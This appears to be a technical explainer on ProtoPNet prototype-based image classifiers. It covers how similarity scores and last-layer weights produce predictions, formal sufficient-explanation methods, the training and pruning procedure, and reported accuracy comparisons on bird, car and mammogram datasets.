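The fitted weights can differ between prototypes. If they were equal, the red-bellied woodpecker's head, with a similarity score of 6.499, would count for about one and a half times as much as its wing, with 4.392. In the 2018 preprint's photograph of a Lincoln sparrow, the prototype for the wing and body has a similarity score of 3.758 and adds 3.938 points, while the head prototype has a score of 2.282 and adds 3.101. Dividing points by scores gives weights of about 1.05 for the wing and body and 1.36 for the head, so the head has the larger weight even though it matches less closely.

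The totals are 22.749 for Lincoln sparrow and 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between the totals, 7.858, which makes the Lincoln sparrow about 2,600 times as probable.

A score sheet can be most useful when the network is wrong. Chen and colleagues show a Wilson's warbler that their network misclassified as a prothonotary warbler, giving that class 18.698 points and the correct one 15.979. Part of the evidence was a prothonotary head prototype that matched the bird's head better than two of the Wilson's warbler prototypes did. A birdwatcher can compare the two heads and dispute that specific match, which a bare probability would not allow.

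The two identical common tern prototypes take up two rows with equal weights. They start the third stage with the same weights and always have the same scores, so they get the same gradients at every step and their weights stay equal. Putting the combined weight on one of them would have shortened the sheet but not lowered the objective.

### A sparse layer can still need a long explanation

Setting all 398,000 off-class weights to zero would make 99.5% of the layer's weights zero, but the model would still use all 2,000 prototypes. Each species would have up to ten rows on its sheet. The two most similar Lincoln sparrow prototypes supply only 31% of that species' total, so a figure that shows only the top few rows leaves out most of the points. The model predicts the species with the highest total, but a reader usually doesn't see the rows for the other 199.

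In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked how many scores a reader would need to be certain of the prediction. They call a set of facts about an image's features an abductive latent explanation if it is logically sufficient for the prediction, meaning that every image for which those facts hold gets the same class.

They illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. Its five prototypes have similarity scores of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the 8 is for a royal penguin's beak. The logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin, and "it has a royal beak" seems to explain why. But another image could have scores of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak is still the best match, with the same score, but the logits are now 137 for emperor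 and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

To find a sufficient set, Soria and colleagues start with the highest similarity score and add the others in descending order. At each step the reader knows the listed scores exactly and also knows that every unlisted score lies between 0 and the lowest listed one, $u$. The algorithm then assumes the worst. For each rival class $k$, it gives every unlisted prototype whichever of these two extreme values helps $k$ most against the predicted class $c$. The prediction is safe if, for every rival,

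$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{E}} (w_{cj} - w_{kj})\, s_j \;>\; u \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{E}} \max(0,\; w_{kj} - w_{cj}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the listed set. The search stops as soon as this holds.

In the small example, two of the four scores are enough. $p_1$ alone guarantees class A 5.89 points, but both class B prototypes could score as high as 3.927, which would give class B 11.78. Adding $p_2$ guarantees class A 10.77 points and lowers the limit on the other scores to 3.256, so class B can have at most 9.77.

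Real networks need many more. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class at the start, and measured the average size of the sufficient set:

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | All predictions | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Car models | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
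| Pet breeds | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The average is above ten everywhere except on the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations listing ten prototypes are misleading, but the averages alone don't establish this. Most correctly classified cars could need fewer than ten prototypes even though their average is 12.3. It is much more plausible that ten are rarely enough for the birds, whose average is above 200.

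The weights are part of the reason. If every own-class weight were 1 and every off-class weight 0, ten scores would be enough whenever the ten highest all belonged to the predicted species, because no other species could then have a higher total. So either prototypes of other species often rank among the top ten, or the weights differ from these values. Small nonzero off-class weights matter a great deal in the worst case. For any two species, 1,980 prototypes belong to neither. If half of these had weights 0.01 higher for the rival than for the predicted species, they could together add 9.9 times $u$ to the rival's lead, almost as much as the rival's own ten prototypes.

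A complete score sheet still gives the network's actual calculation, and the 200 class totals are enough to show which species scored highest. The result applies to showing only the best matches, which illustrate the decision but are seldom enough to guarantee it. The test is also strict, since it lets more than a thousand unlisted prototypes all take their most damaging values at once, and no photograph may be able to produce that combination. A sufficient set also does not show whether a match reflects, for example, the colour of a throat or its shape.

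Incorrect predictions need larger sets than correct ones in all six datasets that had any errors. Soria and colleagues suggest using set size as a sign of uncertainty. This seems reasonable, though a small gap between the top two class scores may give much the same warning with far less computation.

### Using the geometry of the feature space

A second method rules out some of the impossible combinations. The distances between prototypes are fixed after training, so a patch's distance from one prototype limits its possible distances from the others. In the small example, the top-left patch is 0.141 from $p_1$, and $p_1$ is 0.707 from $p_4$. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 0.566 and 0.849 from $p_4$, so its similarity to $p_4$ is at most 1.417.

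Each fact in this kind of explanation concerns one patch and one prototype, and a bird photograph has 98,000 such pairs. The algorithm adds pairs until they guarantee the prediction, then removes the unnecessary ones. It needed 671 pairs on average for correctly classified birds and all 98,000 for incorrectly classified ones. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that people can hardly read explanations this large, but regard the size as a finding about the networks rather than a fault of the method.

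The triangle inequality holds for Euclidean distance but not for cosine similarity, which many later networks use. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the approach to these networks. For cosine similarity, it uses the angle between two vectors, which does obey the inequality. Gaussian prototypes with the same spread in every direction can be converted back to Euclidean distances.

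The argument is different for PIP-Net, which treats each channel of the feature map as a prototype. It applies softmax across the channels, so the similarities at each grid position add up to 1. If the similarities of the listed prototypes add up to 0.9 at some position, no other prototype's similarity can exceed 0.1 there.

The simpler method, which lists the highest scores in order, works for all of these networks. On CUB-200-2011 it gave the following results, with the standard deviation after each average:

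| Network | Accuracy (%) | Scores needed | Share of all prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 ± 218 | 16 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 ± 211 | 5 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 ± 44 | 31 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 ± 156 | 3 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 ± 38 | 2 |

Soria and colleagues credit PIP-Net's short explanations to its last layer, which has few non-zero weights and no negative ones. They describe ProtoPNet's last layer as dense, with every prototype slightly influencing every class, so the networks they tested may be much less sparse than the third stage is meant to make them. Sparse weights probably do help, because a prototype with no weight to either of two classes cannot affect which of them scores higher. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TesNet has no rule against negative weights and still needed fewer than a fifth as many scores as ProtoPNet.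 The range of the similarity function, the number of prototypes and the size of the typical lead also affect the result, and several of these differ between the networks compared. The comparison also uses unpruned networks, and pruning would shorten the explanations.

The geometric methods are much slower than listing the highest scores. For ProtoPNet on the birds, listing the scores took about one second per image, while the tightest geometric method took about 41 minutes on average and still needed 1,349 pairs. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, the geometric methods did not finish within the time limit on the birds.

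## Running the full training schedule, and its measured results

A NeurIPS reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper asked whether projection takes place at every iteration, and suggested summarising the procedure as an algorithm. Projecting at every iteration would be far too slow. With 80 images per gradient step, searching all 5,994 training photographs each time would send about 76 times as many images through the network. ProtoPNet instead trains for several epochs, projects once, fits the last layer, and can then repeat the cycle:

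```
load the pretrained backbone
fill the prototypes with random numbers between 0 and 1
set own-class weights to 1 and off-class weights to -0.5

for each warm-up epoch:
    train the add-on layers and prototypes

for each cycle:
    for each joint epoch:
        train the backbone, add-on layers and prototypes
    project every prototype onto a training patch
    train the last layer

optional: prune prototypes, then train the last layer again
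```

The warm-up happens only once, because later cycles have no random layers that could damage the backbone. Each later cycle begins by training the backbone, add-on layers and prototypes together again, with the last layer frozen. Training continues from the current parameter values, including the projected prototypes. The released code also keeps the fitted last-layer weights instead of resetting them to 1 and −0.5, so from the second cycle on, the cross-entropy gradient for a prototype depends on that prototype's fitted weights. The cluster and separation costs don't depend on these weights, so they act as before.

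Training has to end with a projection, so that the prototypes match their pictures, and then a last-layer fit, because projection moves the prototypes and changes the scores that the last-layer weights were fitted to. The most accurate network in a training run may therefore be unsuitable for use if it comes from the middle of a cycle, before both steps are complete.

### Settings, data and hardware

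The November 2018 version describes a single cycle of eleven epochs of gradient descent, followed by one projection and one fit. Each epoch uses about 240,000 distorted photographs, for a total of about 2.6 million images. The released code runs longer. According to Moffett (2026), each joint phase in ProtoPNet's original schedule lasted ten epochs. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) trained for 50 epochs with the code's default parameters in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

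In the instructions supplied with their code, Chen and colleagues use two scripts to prepare the data. The first crops each photograph to the box around the bird and sorts the results into training and test sets. The second writes the distorted copies of the training photographs to a separate folder. Because the copies exist before training starts, every epoch uses the same distortions. Chen and colleagues recommend four Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics processors or eight of the older K80s.

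For the mammograms, augmentation also balanced the classes. The training set had 1,001 benign and 519 malignant tumours, and rotation, zooming and flipping brought each class to 10,000 images. Each malignant tumour therefore appeared in about 19 versions and each benign one in about ten.

### Pruning

Some prototypes end up on leaves or water, and Chen and colleagues remove many of these automatically after projection. For each prototype, the pruning script finds the nearest latent patches in the training images and counts how many come from the prototype's own class. If the count is below a threshold, the script removes the prototype and all its weights. The usual settings are six patches and a threshold of three. A projected prototype coincides with one patch of its own class, so it is kept if at least two of the other five also come from that class.

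Removing prototypes changes the class totals. In the small example, with own-class weights of 1.5 and off-class weights of 0, class A has 10.77 points and class B has 6.03. Without $p_2$, class A keeps only the 5.89 points from $p_1$, and the prediction changes to class B. Refitting the last layer can correct this. If the weight of $p_1$ rises to 2, class A has 7.85 points and the model predicts it again.

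Wang and colleagues measured both steps on cropped bird images, using a VGG-19 backbone. They tested an ordinary ProtoPNet and two versions that each add one loss term from the group's own network. One version adds the discrimination term, which pushes the prototypes of different species apart, and the other adds the closeness term, which pulls them together.

| | Prototypes removed | Accuracy before (%) | After pruning (%) | After refitting (%) |
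|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 666 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| With discrimination term | 701 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| With closeness term | 409 | 79.7 | 74.7 | 79.4 |

Pruning removed a third of the ordinary ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, but after refitting, its accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points lower, or about 12 test photographs. Most of the temporary drop before refitting probably came from unbalanced point totals between species rather than lost information. A species that loses five of its ten prototypes loses about half its points, which puts it at a disadvantage against species that lose none. The pruning rule sets no minimum per species, so in principle it could remove all ten.

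The rule removes fewer prototypes when training includes the closeness term, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that fewer prototypes lie on the background. But the rule only detects mixed classes, which is not quite the same as detecting background. Chen and colleagues show a yellow-bellied flycatcher whose wing closely resembles wing prototypes from three other species. The rule could easily remove a prototype of such a wing even though it lies on the bird. It could also keep a prototype of open sea if only one species in the dataset appears against it.

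Schlinge and colleagues found that pruning helped much less. In their ResNet-50 networks, it removed about 108 of 2,000 bird prototypes, and the remaining ones covered the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1% on birds and from 82.6% to 81.8% on cars, but rose slightly on a set of animal photographs. They conclude that the removed prototypes still contributed significantly to classification. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a one-point drop, because accuracy across the four bird runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after.

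They also noticed that the last layer became less sparse after pruning, and found this counterintuitive. The percentages imply that the bird network had about 2,800 non-zero weights before pruning and about 3,400 afterwards. Deleting prototypes cannot create non-zero weights, so the increase must come from refitting the layer. Refitting most likely replaced the lost evidence with connections from the remaining prototypes to other species. If so, pruning shortens the list of prototypes but makes each one's role harder to describe.

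### Accuracy in 2018 and 2019

In the 2018 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet only with VGG-16. It classified 74.5% of the cropped bird photographs correctly, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary VGG-16. On uncropped photographs, ProtoPNet reached 71.4% and the ordinary VGG-16 reached 70.4%. Both baseline figures came from another group's paper. A ProtoPNet trained on cropped images of 336×336 pixels reached 74.0%, so its finer grid did not improve accuracy.

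For the 2019 version, Chen and colleagues trained their own baselines on the same enlarged set of cropped photographs and used six backbones:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet (%) | Ordinary network (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

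With VGG-16, ProtoPNet was 1.9 points less accurate than the ordinary network in 2018 and 1.5 points more accurate in 2019. Slightly more than half of that change came from a drop in the ordinary network's accuracy, so a difference of a point or two in such comparisons is weak evidence about the design. It is more informative that, across all six backbones, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network with the two VGG backbones and less accurate with the other four, and that its accuracy varied less between backbones than the ordinary networks' did.

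These figures are now mainly of historical interest because backbones have improved so much. In a 2025 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a single ProtoPNet with DINOv2 features reached 88.2%, more than any of the six ordinary networks in the table.

The mammogram study appears only in the 2018 version. The task was to tell benign tumours from malignant ones in CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of mammograms. ProtoPNet reached 82.6% accuracy on 328 test images, compared with a published 84.0% for VGG-16. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.86, compared with 0.89 in a different published study.

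With so few test images, the standard error of the accuracy is about two points, so the difference between 82.6% and 84.0% could be due to chance. A classifier that always answered "benign" would score 59%. The network's task was also easier than a radiologist's, because Chen and colleagues first used the dataset's outlines to crop a square around each tumour. They describe the study as exploratory and leave the full treatment to separate work.

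### Adding the logits of several networks

Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy further by training several ProtoPNets with different backbones and adding up their logits. The code package includes a notebook for doing this. For class $k$ and $M$ networks, the combined logit is

$$v_k = \sum_{r=1}^{M} v_k^{(r)} = \sum_{r=1}^{M}\sum_{j} w_{kj}^{(r)}\, s_j^{(r)} .$$

The combined model's score for each class is still a sum of weighted similarity scores, so they can all be listed on one long score sheet. Suppose a second network gives the small example's test image 6 points for class A and 8 for class B, so it would choose class B by itself. Adding the first network's 10.77 and 6.03 gives totals of 16.77 for class A and 14.03 for class B, so the combined model chooses class A.

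Three networks with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 backbones together reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped birds, compared with 80.2% for the best of them alone. A combined model reached 80.8% on uncropped birds, and three networks reached 91.4% on a dataset of 196 car models. The benefit of adding more networks falls off quickly. On photographs of dog breeds, Wang and colleagues list 79.7% for one ProtoPNet, 83.6% for three and 84.1% for five.

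The comparison with single ordinary networks flatters ProtoPNet here, since ordinary networks also tend to improve when their outputs are combined.

Each added network makes the explanation longer. Three bird networks have 6,000 prototypes in total, so the explanation has up to 30 rows for each species. The same sparrow's head may appear in all three networks' lists, but a reader cannot merge those rows the way they could merge exact duplicates, because each network measures similarity in its own feature space.

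The logits may also differ in scale. Taking the softmax of the summed logits is the same as multiplying the networks' class probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to 1. A network with very confident predictions can therefore determine the combined prediction even when the other two networks favor a different class. Part of that confidence may come from a longer last-layer fit.

### Repeating the results

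Groups that follow the released procedure can get close to the published accuracy. Wang and colleagues' VGG-19 network reached 78.2% before pruning, within 0.2 points of the 2019 figure. Accuracy varies widely under other training procedures. With squared distance and a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoPNet's accuracy on the birds was 70.2% for Schlinge and colleagues, 73.9% for the Karlsruhe group, 81.1% for Donnelly and colleagues and 84.5% for Moffett and colleagues. Pretraining explains part of this range, since the network that reached 84.5% was pretrained on photographs of plants and animals.

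Moffett and colleagues also blame the networks' high sensitivity to their training settings. Anyone who adapts the method must choose many settings, and often changes the architecture too. Huang (2023), for example, describes a revised ProtoPNet with one add-on layer instead of two. Some of a new variant's gain over ProtoPNet may therefore come from more careful tuning, which is why Willard and colleagues gave every version in their comparison the same search time.

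Another problem is that the original code measures accuracy on the test photographs throughout training, so a user who keeps the best-scoring copy has used the test set to choose the final model. "Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks", which introduces a later variant called PixPNet, treats this as an error in ProtoPNet and its successors and uses separate validation images.

At 80% accuracy on 5,794 photographs, the standard error is about 0.5 points. As a rough estimate, the best of ten equally good copies with independent errors would score about 0.8 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because copies from one training run make mostly the same errors. It is too small to explain the 14-point range for ResNet-50, but it is comparable to many of the differences between published variants.

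Shared software removes some of these obstacles by letting different networks use the same data handling and training loop. CaBRNet, an open-source library for case-based reasoning networks, does this for ProtoPNet and its relatives, as does Willard and colleagues' ProtoPNeXt. Schlinge and colleagues released a third library, QuanProto, which focuses on measurement and includes 22 metrics.

They used it to compare ProtoPNet with ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, and PIP-Net, which treats feature channels as prototypes. To avoid choosing models on test data, they set aside 30% of each dataset for testing. They split the rest into four parts and trained each network four times, using a different part for validation each time. All the networks had ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on ImageNet. The average accuracies were:

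| Dataset | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoPool (%) | PIP-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 70.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Car models | 82.6 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Animals with changed backgrounds (NICO) | 90.0 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Animal attributes (AwA2) | 43.9 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

Schlinge and colleagues used image colours to give NICO's training and test sets different kinds of background. In AwA2, each image has several correct labels out of 49 visible attributes. ProtoPNet's F1 score there, which balances missed labels against false ones, was 91.7%, so the low accuracies probably mean that a prediction counts as correct only if every attribute is right.

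Schlinge and colleagues expected lower accuracy than in the original papers because they changed the training procedure. They distorted the photographs as they loaded them and trained for 100 joint epochs, so each bird network trained on about 620,000 images in total, less than a quarter of the number in the 2018 schedule. These came from about 6,200 different photographs, slightly more than in the standard split, so a shortage of photographs was not the reason. Their search also tried 50 combinations of settings per dataset, so the results show what a reasonable effort produces, not the best each network can do.

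Schlinge and colleagues made one change specifically to ProtoPNet, starting its off-class weights at 0 because the last-layer fit never became sparse when they started at −0.5. The fit may have had too few gradient steps. With Adam at the original learning rate, a weight needs about 5,000 steps to get from −0.5 to 0. At 80 images per step, the enlarged training set of 2018 provides 3,000 steps per epoch, so two epochs are enough. A set of 6,200 photographs provides only 77 steps per epoch, so the same change takes about 65 epochs. A group that replaces the stored copies with distortions made during training therefore needs to lengthen the last-layer fit or start the weights at 0.

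When fitting started from zero, 99.3% of the last-layer weights in the bird network ended at zero. The maximum is 99.5% if every prototype keeps its own-class weight, so about 800 off-class weights remained nonzero. The layer was far less sparse on the other kinds of task, with 60% of weights at zero for NICO and 18% for AwA2.

The comparison also included a count of the prototypes that score at least a tenth as high as the best match on a given photograph. On the birds, the average was 1,348 of 2,000 for ProtoPNet and 68 for PIP-Net. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that ProtoPNet's decisions are complex. But the threshold is very low for the log similarity. If the best score is 4, a prototype at a squared distance of 2 still counts. For any two species, most of the 1,348 also have zero weight to both, so they can't affect which of the two scores higher.

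### A different starting point for the last layer

In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen (2026) reuse the three stages for climate and satellite data. Each channel in climate data is a separate physical variable, such as temperature or wind, whereas the red, green and blue channels of a photograph combine into one colour. A scientist may therefore want to know which variable a prediction relied on.

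This network passes each variable through the same encoder separately and compares the result with prototypes used only for that variable. A linear layer without bias combines all the similarity scores. One of the tasks is to identify the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical rainfall that travels eastward around the globe. Because each variable has its own prototypes, an explanation can include a wind pattern from one training example and a rainfall pattern from another.

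Absolute position matters on a map, unlike in a bird photograph, so for some tasks the network multiplies each prototype's activation map by a learned grid of location weights before taking the maximum. A near-perfect match with a log similarity of 4 gets only 0.8 at a location with a weight of 0.2, so it scores lower than a match with a similarity of 1 at a location with full weight.

The last layer starts with random weights instead of 1 and −0.5, which would give every variable's prototypes the same importance. Narayanan and Bergen want the network to learn which variables matter for which classes, and some variables may not matter at all. But the first stage still freezes the last layer, so gradient descent initially works with these random weights. If a class A prototype starts with a weight of −0.2 to class A and 0.3 to class B, cross-entropy pushes class A images away from it while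 the cluster cost pulls them closer. The conflict can last until the third stage, when the last layer's weights are first trained.

Their schedule also runs the first and third stages in every cycle but projects the prototypes only at intervals chosen for the task. The first stage adds a loss term that keeps prototypes at least a set distance apart. In the third stage, the L1 penalty covers the whole weight matrix, including the weights that ProtoPNet leaves unpenalised. This allows training to remove an irrelevant variable entirely and stops the weights from growing without limit when the training examples are easy to separate.
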